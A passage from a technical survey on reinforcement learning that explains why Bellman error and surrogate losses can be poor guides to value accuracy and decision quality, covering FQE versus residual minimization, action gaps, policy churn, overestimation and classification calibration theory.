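| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07, 0.63 | 483.69, 0.10 |

FQE's value estimates were more accurate than BRM's on all 25 noisy datasets. On HalfCheetah at noise 0.5, FQE's value error was half as large as BRM's, even though its Bellman error was about 1,600 times as large. BRM's Bellman error on HalfCheetah fell from 2.02 at noise 0.1 to 0.09 at noise 0.5, while its value error rose from 0.36 to 0.50. A developer who looked only at the Bellman error would have thought the noisiest dataset gave the best value function.

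The comparison slightly favors FQE because its averages exclude the several runs that diverged on HalfCheetah at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2. This doesn't affect the finding that BRM's Bellman errors stayed low whether or not its values were accurate.

Rawat repeated the comparison on a standard economic growth model, in which the state is a stock of capital plus a productivity level and the action is how much capital to carry forward. The dataset had 2,000 transitions but covered only 11 of the 4,795 possible combinations of state and action. Over ten runs, BRM's mean Bellman error on the data was about 1,500 times lower than FQE's. The value errors over all combinations were 7.38 for BRM and 7.31 for FQE, a difference well within chance. A lower Bellman error again did not mean more accurate values, but this time FQE had no clear advantage. Rawat's test is harsher because nearly all of the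 combinations in the average were missing from the dataset.

### Where Bellman error is informative

Bellman error tracks value error more closely among networks trained by the same method. Fujimoto and colleagues took networks trained on datasets with different noise levels, measured both errors on fresh data from the target policy, and calculated the correlation for each method. For BRM it was between 0.74 and 0.99 in all five tasks. For FQE it was between 0.72 and 0.81 in four tasks but only 0.11 on Humanoid, even after the researchers dropped the 30 percent of FQE networks with the highest Bellman errors. Their explanation is that a method tends to produce similar biases each time, so errors cancel to about the same extent in all of its networks. The upper bound on value error also applies here, because the data come from the policy under evaluation. This helps explain why BRM was reasonably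 accurate on-policy.

On data from noise level 0.1, these correlations were no longer consistently positive. For BRM they were negative in every task, from −0.46 to −0.83, so networks with lower Bellman errors tended to have higher value errors. For FQE they ranged from 0.85 on Hopper to −0.90 on Walker2d, so one could not predict the sign for a new task.

Earlier work on a different problem had reached a similar conclusion. In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016) found that algorithms that search for a policy by directly maximizing its value did much better than ones that minimize the Bellman residual. According to the summary of this result in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, the residual can be a poor guide unless the training states match those that the best policy visits.

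### A good update with an uninformative loss

Fujimoto and colleagues found that FQE's own loss had nearly the same correlations with value error as the Bellman error did, including the −0.90 on Walker2d, even though FQE was the more accurate method.

A method can reliably improve its value estimates even if its loss doesn't measure their accuracy. One exact round of FQE replaces each estimate with its target, so each new value error equals the discount factor $\gamma$ times the expected old value error at the next step. If the round covers every state and action, the largest value error becomes at most $\gamma$ times as large as before.

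In the earlier example, every value estimate is 100 too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, each estimate starts the first round 1 above its target, so the squared loss is 1. A perfect fit reduces the loss to 0 but the value error only to 99. After the next refresh the loss is 0.98, and another perfect fit reduces it to 0 and the value error to about 98. It takes 459 rounds to get the value error below 1. Each round reduces the value error, but the loss reaches 0 every time, even in the first round, when 99 percent of the error remains.

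With gaps in the data, FQE depends on how well the network generalizes to the missing transitions. Suppose, for example, that the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ earns a reward of 1 and everything afterwards earns 0, so the true values are 1 and 0. The dataset again contains only the first step, and both estimates start at 0. FQE computes a target of $1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 1$ and gets $s_0$ right. BRM instead raises the estimate for $s_0$ while lowering the one for $s_1$, until they reach about 0.5 and −0.5. The Bellman error on this dataset is then zero, but the estimate for $s_0$ is only about half its true value.

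FQE succeeded here because the estimate for $s_1$ happened to be right already. If that estimate had started at 5, FQE would have given $s_0$ a value of 5.95, while BRM would have ended at about 3, which is closer to the truth. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that FQE needs good generalization during training, whereas supervised learning needs it only afterwards, and they suggest that this makes the choice of training settings matter more.

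In the robot tasks, too, BRM's estimates on noisy data tended to be close to 0, and they were usually closer to the value of the noisy policy than to that of the target policy. When the researchers replaced the target with a much weaker policy, BRM's estimates on the noisiest datasets did not change, so they depended little on the policy being evaluated.

FQE isn't always the safer choice, though. *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point* (Scherrer, 2010) compared two solutions for linear models: the one at which repeated fitting stops changing (the TD fixed point) and the one with the smallest Bellman error. One of its examples adds rewards to the one-weight model from the previous section, which estimates $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. If the first state earns 1, the second earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.8, the true values are 1 and 0.

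| Solution | Weight $w$ | Estimates | Root-mean-square value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible fit | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Smallest Bellman error | −1.15 | −1.15, −2.31 | 2.2 |
| TD fixed point | 5 | 5, 10 | 7.6 |

At $w = 5$ the targets are 9 and 8, and the best fit to them is again $w = 5$, so repeated fitting stops there. As the discount factor approaches 5/6, this fixed point goes to infinity, while the solution with the smallest Bellman error stays bounded.

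Scherrer also simulated random chains of up to 30 states. The TD fixed point was more accurate in more than half of the cases, but its errors were sometimes so large that minimizing the Bellman error was better on average. The theoretical reason is that a small Bellman error puts an upper limit on value error, as in the bounds above, while the TD fixed point has no such limit in general. The limit can be very loose, but it rules out the worst failures.

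### Residuals over more than one step

The errors cancel so much because the Bellman equation compares each estimate with one only a step away. Comparing estimates that are further apart reveals more of a shared error. With a discount factor of 0.99, the overestimate of 100 produces a Bellman error of 1 over one step, about 2 over two steps and about 63 over a hundred. Comparing an estimate with the complete return, as Monte Carlo regression does, reveals the full overestimate.

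Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, use this idea for data from another policy. They mix one-step and two-step residuals, with a weight $\alpha$ on the two-step part, and show that the largest value error is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)(1+\alpha\gamma)}$$

times the largest mixed residual. At a discount factor of 0.99, going from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ lowers this factor from 100 to about 50. The price is more noise, because the two-step residual needs a product of two importance-sampling ratios. Intermediate mixtures gave better value estimates in some of their harder simulations, but Biswas and colleagues caution that a small residual on their tests still need not mean a small value error.

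*Bellman Calibration for $V$-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks for systematic errors by grouping states with similar predicted values and comparing each group's average prediction with its average Bellman target. This can correct a trained value function without assuming that the network can represent the true values. But the targets still extend only one step ahead, so the overestimate of 100 would appear in each group as a difference of only 1.

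With language models, the comparison can span a whole episode. In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) add up the residuals over a complete answer and square the total, instead of squaring the residual at each token. Most of the intermediate value estimates cancel in the sum, leaving a comparison between the estimated value of the prompt and the reward the answer earned, plus a term for how far the model has moved from its starting version. Errors at individual tokens may also cancel, but this does no harm because the regret depends on their signed sum.

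Yuan and colleagues used residual minimization to train a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, then tested it on six benchmarks. With one answer per prompt, it averaged 42.9 percent, against 41.9 for PPO. With four answers per prompt, it averaged 45.4 percent, against 44.1 for GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of training a critic. The conditions favored residual minimization because, in text generation, the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state, and because each training step used fresh answers from the current model. The benchmarks measured whether the model's answers were correct, not how accurate its values were. In a two-action example, they also show that direct minimization finds the best solution, while an iterative version that freezes part of the target, as FQE does, gets stuck on a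 worse one.

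## Can value estimates improve while the policy gets worse?

Value estimates can improve while the policy gets worse. A greedy policy depends only on the order of the estimated action values, so an update can bring the estimates closer to the true values on average and still give a worse action the highest estimate.

*Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) gives an example with two states, A and B, whose true values are 10 and 5. The agent moves to whichever state has the higher estimated value.

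| Estimates for A, B | Squared error in each state | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 0 | 25 | A (right) |
| 7, 8 | 9 | B (wrong) |

### Training that abandons the best policy

Weaver and Baxter also built a small two-state process in which training itself makes the policy worse. From either state, action $a_1$ leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2, and action $a_2$ reverses these probabilities. The only reward is 1 for a step from B to B, so the best policy always takes $a_2$. With a discount factor of 0.5, the true values under this policy are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B.

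The model has a single weight $w$ and estimates $2w$ for A and $w$ for B. The agent heads for the state with the higher estimate, so it follows the best policy only if $w$ is negative. Training started at $w = -10$, with the right policy but terrible estimates of −20 and −10. The data came from the best policy, which spends 20 percent of its time in A and 80 percent in B. TD(1), a version of TD learning that fits complete returns, converges to the weight with the smallest squared error over those visits:

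$$w = \frac{0.2 \times 2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 1 \times 1.44}{0.2 \times 2^2 + 0.8 \times 1^2} = 0.88$$

The estimates are now 1.76 and 0.88. The mean squared error has fallen from about 190 to 0.5, but the agent heads for A. Always taking $a_1$ is the worst of the four deterministic policies, with true values of 0.04 and 0.24.

This happens because both true values are positive, and the model's form allows positive estimates only if it ranks A above B. A separate weight for each state would solve the problem. If the agent counted the immediate reward when choosing, it would choose correctly in B but still wrongly in A.

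The same thing can happen in a real game. Weaver and Baxter trained many backgammon networks by self-play and tested them against a fixed program, PUBEVAL. In about half of the runs, the win rate rose, dropped noticeably and then recovered. To find out whether value error was falling during the drop, they took a network from the declining phase and let it keep playing unchanged while a copy learned from its games. They estimated the true values of 2,000 positions by playing each one out 200 times.

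The copy's win rate against PUBEVAL fell from 0.46 to 0.30. Its value error rose at first, which would explain a worse policy, but then halved while the win rate kept falling. This result comes from a single run of a network with no hidden layer. In the self-play experiment, the decline was temporary, and the networks whose win rate dipped eventually won about 80 percent of their games, much like the others. Still, someone who stopped training during the dip because the value estimates were improving would have picked a poor player.

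### Learning relative values

Weaver and Baxter proposed training on the differences between states' values instead of on the values themselves. Their method, STD($\lambda$), applies when each decision leads to one of two possible next states. It compares the state the agent reached with the other and adjusts the estimated difference in their values. In the two-state process, every starting point led to a weight near −0.98, which gives the best policy.

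Another test compared TD learning with STD($\lambda$) on the acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging from a high bar. The model had one weight, and its sign determined whether the model followed a reasonable hand-written policy or the exact opposite. The hand-written policy earned a discounted return of about 24.4, and its opposite earned about 0.4. Both methods learned from the hand-written policy's behavior. TD learning converged to the opposite policy, while STD($\lambda$) converged to the hand-written one.

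However, the method learns a difference between two states' values that is weighted by how often the observed policy goes to each, rather than the true difference. If the true values are 10 and 5 and the policy chooses each state half the time, the target is $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$, which has the right sign. If the policy goes to the worse state 80 percent of the time, the target is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 5 = -2$, and the method learns the wrong order. It is therefore better at preserving a good policy than at correcting a bad one. The method also requires knowing which state the agent would have reached otherwise, and many environments don't reveal that.

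### How much a value error can cost

A small value error cannot do unlimited damage. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit that holds for every finite environment. Write $Q^*$ and $V^*$ for the values of the best policy. If every estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*(s,a)$, then the greedy policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

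$$V^*(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{in every state } s$$

The agent chooses action $b$ over the best action $a$ only if $\hat Q(s,b) \ge \hat Q(s,a)$. Since each estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the true value of $b$ is at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of $a$. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, so the largest total loss $L$ satisfies $L \le 2\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which rearranges to the bound $L \le 2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the agent instead estimates state values and uses a known model of the environment to look one step ahead, the numerator is $2\gamma\varepsilon$. Rawat gives this bound as $198\varepsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.99.

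Losses this large are possible. Suppose there is one state with two actions, *work*, which earns 2, and *rest*, which earns 0, and both lead back to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.99, working forever is worth 200, and resting once before going back to work is worth 198. If the agent estimates the first value 1 too low and the second 1 too high, both estimates are 199. If it then breaks the tie in favor of *rest*, it will rest forever and earn 0 instead of 200. Value errors of about half a percent have then caused a loss exactly equal to the bound.

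The worst case can also occur with more than one state. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012) constructs, for any number of rounds, a deterministic process in which repeated fitting with small errors produces a policy as bad as the bound for that procedure allows.

Developers can't calculate $\varepsilon$ without knowing the best policy's values, but they can replace it with the largest Bellman error over all states. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a set of lecture notes, does this by combining two bounds and gets a factor of $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 19,800 at a discount factor of 0.99. A direct comparison reduces the factor to $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 200, because the best policy's values and the greedy policy's values each differ from the estimates by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest Bellman error. This bound still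 requires the largest error over all states, while training logs record an average over a batch.

Singh and Yee add that a policy can lose little discounted return and yet fail the task completely. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal on the tenth move and the discount factor is 0.5, the best return is about 0.002, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.002.

### The action gap

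The bound assumes that the errors are just large enough to reverse the order of the actions at every step. In the example with *work* and *rest*, errors of slightly more than 1 can make the agent lose all its reward. Errors of 0.9 don't reduce its reward at all, even though the bound allows a loss of 180 for errors of that size.

Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the action gap to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly with inaccurate values. The *action gap* of a state is the difference between the true values of its two actions. If both estimates are off by less than half the gap, the greedy choice is right, and making the estimates more accurate doesn't change it. If the gap is tiny, the choice may be wrong, but the mistake loses very little value. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) likewise attributes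 the harm to the cases in between, where the gap is about as large as the error and neither is small.

To turn this into a bound, Farahmand assumes that small gaps are rare. Among the states that the best policy visits, the share with a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most $c\,t^\zeta$, where a larger $\zeta$ means fewer small gaps. A wrong choice costs at most $2\varepsilon$ and can only happen where the gap is at most $2\varepsilon$. Multiplying the cost by the share of such states gives

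$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; C \times 2\varepsilon \times c\,(2\varepsilon)^\zeta$$

where $C$ accounts for later steps and for how far the greedy policy may stray from the states that the best policy visits. With $\zeta = 1$, halving the largest value error divides the bound by four. If only the root-mean-square error is known, which is closer to what a squared loss measures, halving it divides the bound by about 2.5.

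Farahmand showed the effect on a random walk along a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95. Over $k$ rounds of value iteration, the value error shrank roughly in proportion to $0.95^k$ and the policy's loss roughly in proportion to $0.95^{1.85k}$. At those rates, 50 rounds cut the value error to about 8 percent of its starting level and the policy's loss to about 0.9 percent.

*Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) extends the argument to any finite number of actions and to values learned from $n$ recorded transitions. *Regret* is the shortfall of a policy's expected return from the best achievable. In earlier analyses, regret shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as the value error. Hu and colleagues show that when states are continuous and the value model is linear, regret typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$,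 so a hundred times more data reduces the value error by a factor of 10 and the regret by a factor of 100. With a finite number of states, regret falls exponentially once the value errors are small enough compared with the smallest nonzero gap.

In a simulated test of the $1/n$ rate, regret fell in proportion to about $n^{-0.96}$. The simulated problem had two actions, and the test used sample sizes from 64 to 512 transitions, with 70 repetitions at each size. The theorem needs data that cover the relevant states and actions, and a model that can represent the targets at every round of fitting. It also needs accurate estimates at each state and action separately, which a low average loss doesn't guarantee.

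When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, there is no gap between the best action and the next best. But near a smooth peak, a small error in the action reduces value only roughly in proportion to the error's square. If the true value of action $a$ is $-a^2$ and the critic adds an error of $0.1a$, the agent chooses 0.05 instead of 0 and loses 0.0025 in value. Doubling the critic's error quadruples the lost value. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) generalizes this by relating the error in the chosen action to how quickly value falls away from the best action. In *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026) prove under smoothness conditions that if the error in the critic's slope with respect to the action shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$ after $k$ episodes, the value lost per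 episode shrinks like $1/k$. The quality of the policy here depends on the accuracy of that slope, which the usual critic loss doesn't measure.

Some algorithms deliberately make value estimates less accurate to get a better policy. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) studies update rules that preserve the best action but widen the gap between its value and those of the other actions. One of them, advantage learning, lowers the values of the other actions below their true level. In the paper's experiments, a simple change to the Bellman update significantly improved performance, even though the wider gaps would increase a measure of value error.

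### Overestimation from the maximum

The maximum in Q-learning's target introduces value error because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the average is almost 1.

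Overestimation does harm by raising some action values more than others. As in the three-room corridor, raising them all by the same amount would leave the greedy policy unchanged. Suppose the agent can either take a sure reward of 0.3 or move to the state with the two worthless actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average target for moving is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, although its true value is 0. If the noise changes from one update to the next, the estimate for moving settles around 0.45, and the agent gives up the sure reward.

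The noise was harmless in the second state, where both actions were equally good, but it spread back and harmed the choice one step earlier. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* warns that such spreading can make an action look best even if its true value is far below that of the best action. A wide action gap therefore doesn't protect against errors from a heavily overestimated part of the environment.

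Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy, *double Q-learning*, in 2010. It uses one set of estimates to pick the next action and a second set to value it. If the two sets have independent errors, the second set's estimate for the chosen action is correct on average, so the average target for moving is 0 and the agent takes the sure reward. In 2016 van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver published a version for deep networks, which uses the live network to pick the action and the target network to value it. The two networks' errors are related, so some overestimation can remain.

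### Greedy policies that change at every update

In deep networks, the order of the actions is unstable. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested two agents on 15 Atari games. They found that a single gradient update changed the greedy action in about 9 percent of states for the deep version of double Q-learning and about 6 percent for the other agent. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10 percent of states, the median guess was 1,000.

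Churn continued late in training, after scores had stopped changing, with each update changing about 5 percent of greedy actions. At a churn rate of 10 percent per update, an agent that makes 10 million updates changes its greedy action a million times in the average state.

Schaul and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Churn stayed high when they fixed the dataset, and also when they replaced the moving TD targets with observed returns, so even ordinary regression produces it. It dropped sharply when they trained only a linear model on top of a frozen network. Advantage learning also reduced it substantially, which is expected if small gaps between action values make their ranking easy to reverse. They attribute churn to noisy updates from small batches, each of which changes the network's outputs in all states, including those not in the batch.

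Performance can stay high despite so much churn because many choices hardly affect the outcome. The controls may do nothing while a character is falling, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. Churn can even help, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries more actions. Deep Q-learning agents normally explore by taking a small share of random actions, but the double Q-learning agent still did well in many games without them. When it also acted with a target network that changed only every 120,000 frames, its performance collapsed in most games.

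But exploration doesn't require nearly this much churn. A separate network that chose the actions and changed only about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) treats the rest of the churn as a problem to reduce. It describes a feedback loop in which unintended changes to the values alter the policy, and unintended changes to the policy alter the values the network has to learn next. This loop biases later updates.

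## When does minimizing a surrogate loss lead to good decisions?

Minimizing a suitable surrogate loss leads to the best possible decisions if the model is flexible enough to represent the minimum. When the loss is above its minimum, it only limits how bad the decisions can be. The basic theory covers single decisions, in which no action affects a later state, and starts with classification.

### Why classifiers don't minimize their error rate

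Suppose a model labels each case +1 or −1 by computing a score $f(x)$ from the case's description $x$ and taking the score's sign. People care about the error rate, the share of cases labeled wrongly. But the error rate doesn't change until some score crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an optimizer no direction. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) adds that minimizing the error rate directly is computationally intractable for many kinds of models.

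Classifiers therefore minimize a *surrogate loss* $\phi(\alpha)$, where $\alpha = y f(x)$ is positive if the score has the same sign as the true label $y$. Common choices are:

- *Hinge loss*, $\max(0, 1-\alpha)$, which support vector machines use.
- *Logistic loss*, $\ln(1 + e^{-\alpha})$, the usual choice for neural networks.
- *Squared loss*, $(1-\alpha)^2$, which equals $(f(x) - y)^2$ because $y$ is 1 or −1.

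Even the best classifier makes mistakes if identical descriptions come with different labels. If 55 percent of the cases with a given description are labeled +1, the best classifier answers +1 for that description and is wrong 45 percent of the time. The theory therefore uses *excess risk*, the expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any function of $x$ could achieve. If each correct label earns a reward of 1, the excess error rate equals the regret.

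### Calibration

If a description's label is +1 with probability $\eta$, a score of $s$ has an expected surrogate loss of $\eta\,\phi(s) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-s)$. The loss is *calibrated* if, for every $\eta$ other than 1/2, a score with the wrong sign can't bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value.

For squared loss, the best score is $2\eta - 1$, and the excess loss of any other score is its squared distance from that point. When $\eta = 0.7$, the best score is 0.4, so every negative score has an excess loss above 0.16. A negative score also raises the error rate from 0.3 to 0.7, an excess of 0.4. For hinge loss with the same $\eta$, the best score is 1, with an expected loss of 0.6. Every negative score has an expected loss above 1, so its excess loss is greater than 0.4, the excess error.

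Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there, so a kink at zero breaks calibration. Their example is a loss equal to $e^{-2\alpha}$ for $\alpha \le 0$ and $e^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha > 0$, which is convex and always decreasing. When the probability $\eta$ of the positive label is between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected loss is lowest at a score of exactly 0, which doesn't favor either label.

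The rule that turns scores into decisions matters too. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2022) considers hinge loss with a threshold of 1 instead of 0. If the positive label has probability $\eta = 0.7$, a score of 1 gives the right label, but a score of 0.999 gives the wrong one even though its expected loss is only 0.0004 higher.

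### From excess loss to excess error

Bartlett and colleagues' main theorem relates the two kinds of excess risk. Write $R(f)$ for the error rate, $R_\phi(f)$ for the expected surrogate loss, and a star for the lowest achievable value of each. Then for every function $f$ and every distribution of the data,

$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \;\le\; R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*$$

The *transfer function* $\psi$ depends only on the surrogate. For a convex, calibrated loss, $\psi(\theta)$ is how much more expected loss a score of 0 has than the best score when the two labels' probabilities differ by $\theta$. The proof compares excess error with excess loss at each description, as above, then averages over descriptions. The inequality still holds after averaging because $\psi$ is convex.

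The theorem also shows that calibration is equivalent to *consistency*, which means that for every data distribution, driving the excess surrogate loss to zero drives the excess error rate to zero.

| Surrogate | $\psi(\theta)$ | Excess error allowed by an excess loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\theta$ | 0.01 |
| Squared | $\theta^2$ | 0.10 |
| Logistic | about $\theta^2/2$ for small $\theta$ | 0.14 |

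Rescaling a loss changes the last column, but it can't turn a quadratic relationship into a linear one. With squared loss, the excess loss must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the allowed error.

No better bound of this form is possible. Suppose every case is +1 with probability 0.55. The score that minimizes squared loss is then 0.1, with a loss of 0.99. A model that scores every case just below 0 has a loss of 1.00 and is wrong 55 percent of the time instead of 45, so an excess loss of 0.01 comes with an excess error of 0.1. A model that scores every case 0.2 also has a loss of 1.00, but it always chooses the more likely label.

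A small excess surrogate loss can allow a much larger excess error when the two labels are almost equally likely. Bartlett and colleagues prove tighter bounds for data in which such cases are rare, and similar results exist for reinforcement learning when small action gaps are rare. For example, if the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.75, an excess squared loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of at most 0.02.

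### Piecewise-linear losses

Hinge loss has a linear transfer function because it is *polyhedral*, meaning convex and made of straight pieces. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) proves that every consistent polyhedral surrogate limits regret to a constant times the excess loss. This holds for any task with finitely many possible labels and predictions, including ranking. The paper also proves that for smooth losses with enough curvature, the bound on regret can't be better than the order of the square root of the excess loss.

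Smooth losses are often faster to learn, though, so this doesn't make hinge loss the better choice overall. With $n$ examples, the excess loss typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for a smooth surrogate and $1/\sqrt n$ for a polyhedral one. The regret bound for the smooth surrogate depends on the square root of its excess loss, so both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. A smooth surrogate's loss can therefore fall much faster than its bound on regret.

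Finocchiaro and colleagues show that every polyhedral loss is consistent for some task with finitely many predictions, though perhaps not the one its designers intended. Researchers had proposed and adopted several surrogates for top-$k$ classification, in which a model gets $k$ guesses, before others proved them inconsistent for that task.

### Choosing an action from logged rewards

*The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2008) studies decisions for which the log contains only the reward of the chosen action. For example, when a website shows a visitor one advertisement, the log doesn't include whether the visitor would have clicked on another. The simplest method is to train a model to predict the reward of each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. The paper notes that the regret of this method scales with the square root of the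 model's excess squared loss.

The bound takes only a few steps to derive. Let $q(x,a)$ be the true expected reward and $e(x,a)$ the error in its prediction. If the model chooses $b$ over the best action $a^*$, the prediction for $b$ must be at least as high, so

$$q(x,a^*) - q(x,b) \;\le\; e(x,b) - e(x,a^*)$$

The square of the right-hand side is at most $2\left(e(x,b)^2 + e(x,a^*)^2\right)$, and therefore at most twice the sum of the squared errors over all $K$ actions. If the log chose actions uniformly at random, the mean squared error $m$ gives each action a weight of $1/K$, so the sum averages $Km$. The square of the average regret can't exceed the average of the squared regret, which gives

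$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{2Km}$$

With two actions and $m = 0.01$, the regret can be as high as 0.2. With ten actions, the limit rises to about 0.45.

Suppose visitors click on one advertisement 60 percent of the time and on another 40 percent. A model that predicts 0.5 for both has an error of 0.1 on each, so $m = 0.01$. If it breaks the tie by choosing the second advertisement, its regret is 0.2.

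Like the squared TD loss, the logged loss here includes randomness that $m$ leaves out. Even perfect predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 have a squared loss of 0.24 on actual clicks. Predicting 0.5 for both advertisements, which doesn't distinguish between them, raises the loss by only 0.01, to 0.25. Putting that raw loss of 0.25 into the formula gives a limit of 1, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

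The guarantee is weaker when some actions are logged less often than others. If the rarest action has probability $p$ in every situation, $1/p$ replaces $K$. With $p = 0.01$ and $m = 0.01$, the limit is about 1.4, which is again too high to rule anything out.

Beygelzimer and Langford's method trains a classifier to pick the better action instead of predicting rewards. Suppose two advertisements were shown equally often. Each click becomes a training example labeled with the advertisement shown, and each showing without a click becomes one labeled with the other advertisement. The policy's regret is then at most the classifier's excess error rate. With $K$ actions, the method uses a tree of pairwise comparisons, and the regret is at most $K-1$ times the excess error rate. Beygelzimer and Langford prove that no reduction to binary classification can improve on this bound.

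The classifier still needs a surrogate loss, however. If it trains on squared loss, the bound on regret is again the square root of the excess loss, so with an excess loss of 0.04, regret can be as high as 0.2. Hinge loss would keep the bound linear.

### Policy learning as weighted classification

Bennett and Kallus (2020), in *Efficient Policy Learning from Surrogate-Loss Classification Reductions*, start from a similar idea, with medical treatment as an example. A policy chooses treatment +1 or −1 according to the sign of a score $g(x)$. For each patient in the log, let $T$ be the treatment, $Y$ the outcome and $p_T$ the probability with which the old policy chose that treatment. Then

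$$z = \frac{T\,Y}{p_T}$$

is an unbiased estimate of how much better treatment +1 is than treatment −1 for such patients, provided that $x$ includes everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Apart from a constant, the policy's value is proportional to the average of

$$z\,\operatorname{sign}(g(x)) = |z|\,\big(1 - 2 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\operatorname{sign}(g(x)) \ne \operatorname{sign}(z)]\big)$$

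The bracketed condition is 1 when the signs differ and 0 otherwise. Maximizing the policy's value therefore means minimizing a weighted error rate in which the sign of $z$ is the label and its size is the weight. If a coin flip assigned the treatments, a patient who received +1 and had an outcome of 3 becomes an example labeled +1 with weight 6, and one who received −1 and had an outcome of 1 becomes an example labeled −1 with weight 2. Replacing the weighted error with a weighted surrogate makes the problem practical to optimize.

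Bennett and Kallus prove that, as in ordinary classification, the excess surrogate loss bounds the policy's regret from above through a transfer function. The result requires *correct specification*, which means that the available score functions include one that minimizes the surrogate loss over all functions. This is a stronger requirement than including the best policy, which needs only the right sign for each patient. With logistic loss, the score must also equal the logarithm of the ratio of the average weight for +1 to the average weight for −1. They warn that with simple policies, such as linear ones, the surrogate could lead to systematically wrong decisions, but they consider the condition more reasonable for neural networks.

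Even with a good surrogate, the policy with the lowest training loss need not be the best one to learn from limited data. In simulations, Bennett and Kallus compared ordinary minimization of the logistic surrogate with a method that uses the same loss but combines the information in the data differently. The new method's policies typically had 10 to 20 percent less regret, and the benefit tended to be largest with small datasets. For linear policies, ordinary minimization finds the lowest training loss by construction, so the new method's better policies had training losses at least as high.

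### When the best rule is out of reach

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem compares a classifier with the best among all functions. A model with too few weights can't represent every function, which is why TD learning moved away from the best policy in Weaver and Baxter's two-state process. Laws or fairness requirements can also restrict which functions are allowed. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) shows that under such restrictions, a calibrated surrogate can give a lower loss to the worse of two allowed functions.

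Suppose a hospital may treat a group of patients only if it also treats every more severe group. Mild, moderate and severe cases make up 20, 60 and 20 percent of patients, and treatment is the right choice for 90, 30 and 90 percent of them. The two best permitted rules are:

| Rule | Error rate | Lowest squared loss | Lowest hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only severe cases | 0.38 | 0.776 | 0.60 |
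| Treat everyone | 0.46 | 0.744 | 0.68 |

Squared loss is lower for the worse rule because it gives extra weight to the mild group, where the right choice is clearest. Hinge loss ranks the rules correctly, and the two rules' hinge losses differ by 0.08, the same as their error rates. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that hinge losses are the only surrogates that guarantee the right choice under every restriction of this kind.

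Even hinge loss can fail if the form of the score is also restricted. Suppose the hospital's score must be a straight line that doesn't fall with severity. The lowest possible hinge loss is then 0.92, which comes from giving every patient a score of 1. The hospital then treats all patients, although a line with scores of −3, −1 and 1 would treat only the severe cases.

One response is to change the standard of comparison. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, define a surrogate as *$\mathcal{H}$-consistent* if approaching the lowest surrogate loss within a class of functions $\mathcal{H}$ also means approaching the lowest error rate within that class. An *$\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound* relates the two at every level of loss. For squared loss, it can take the form

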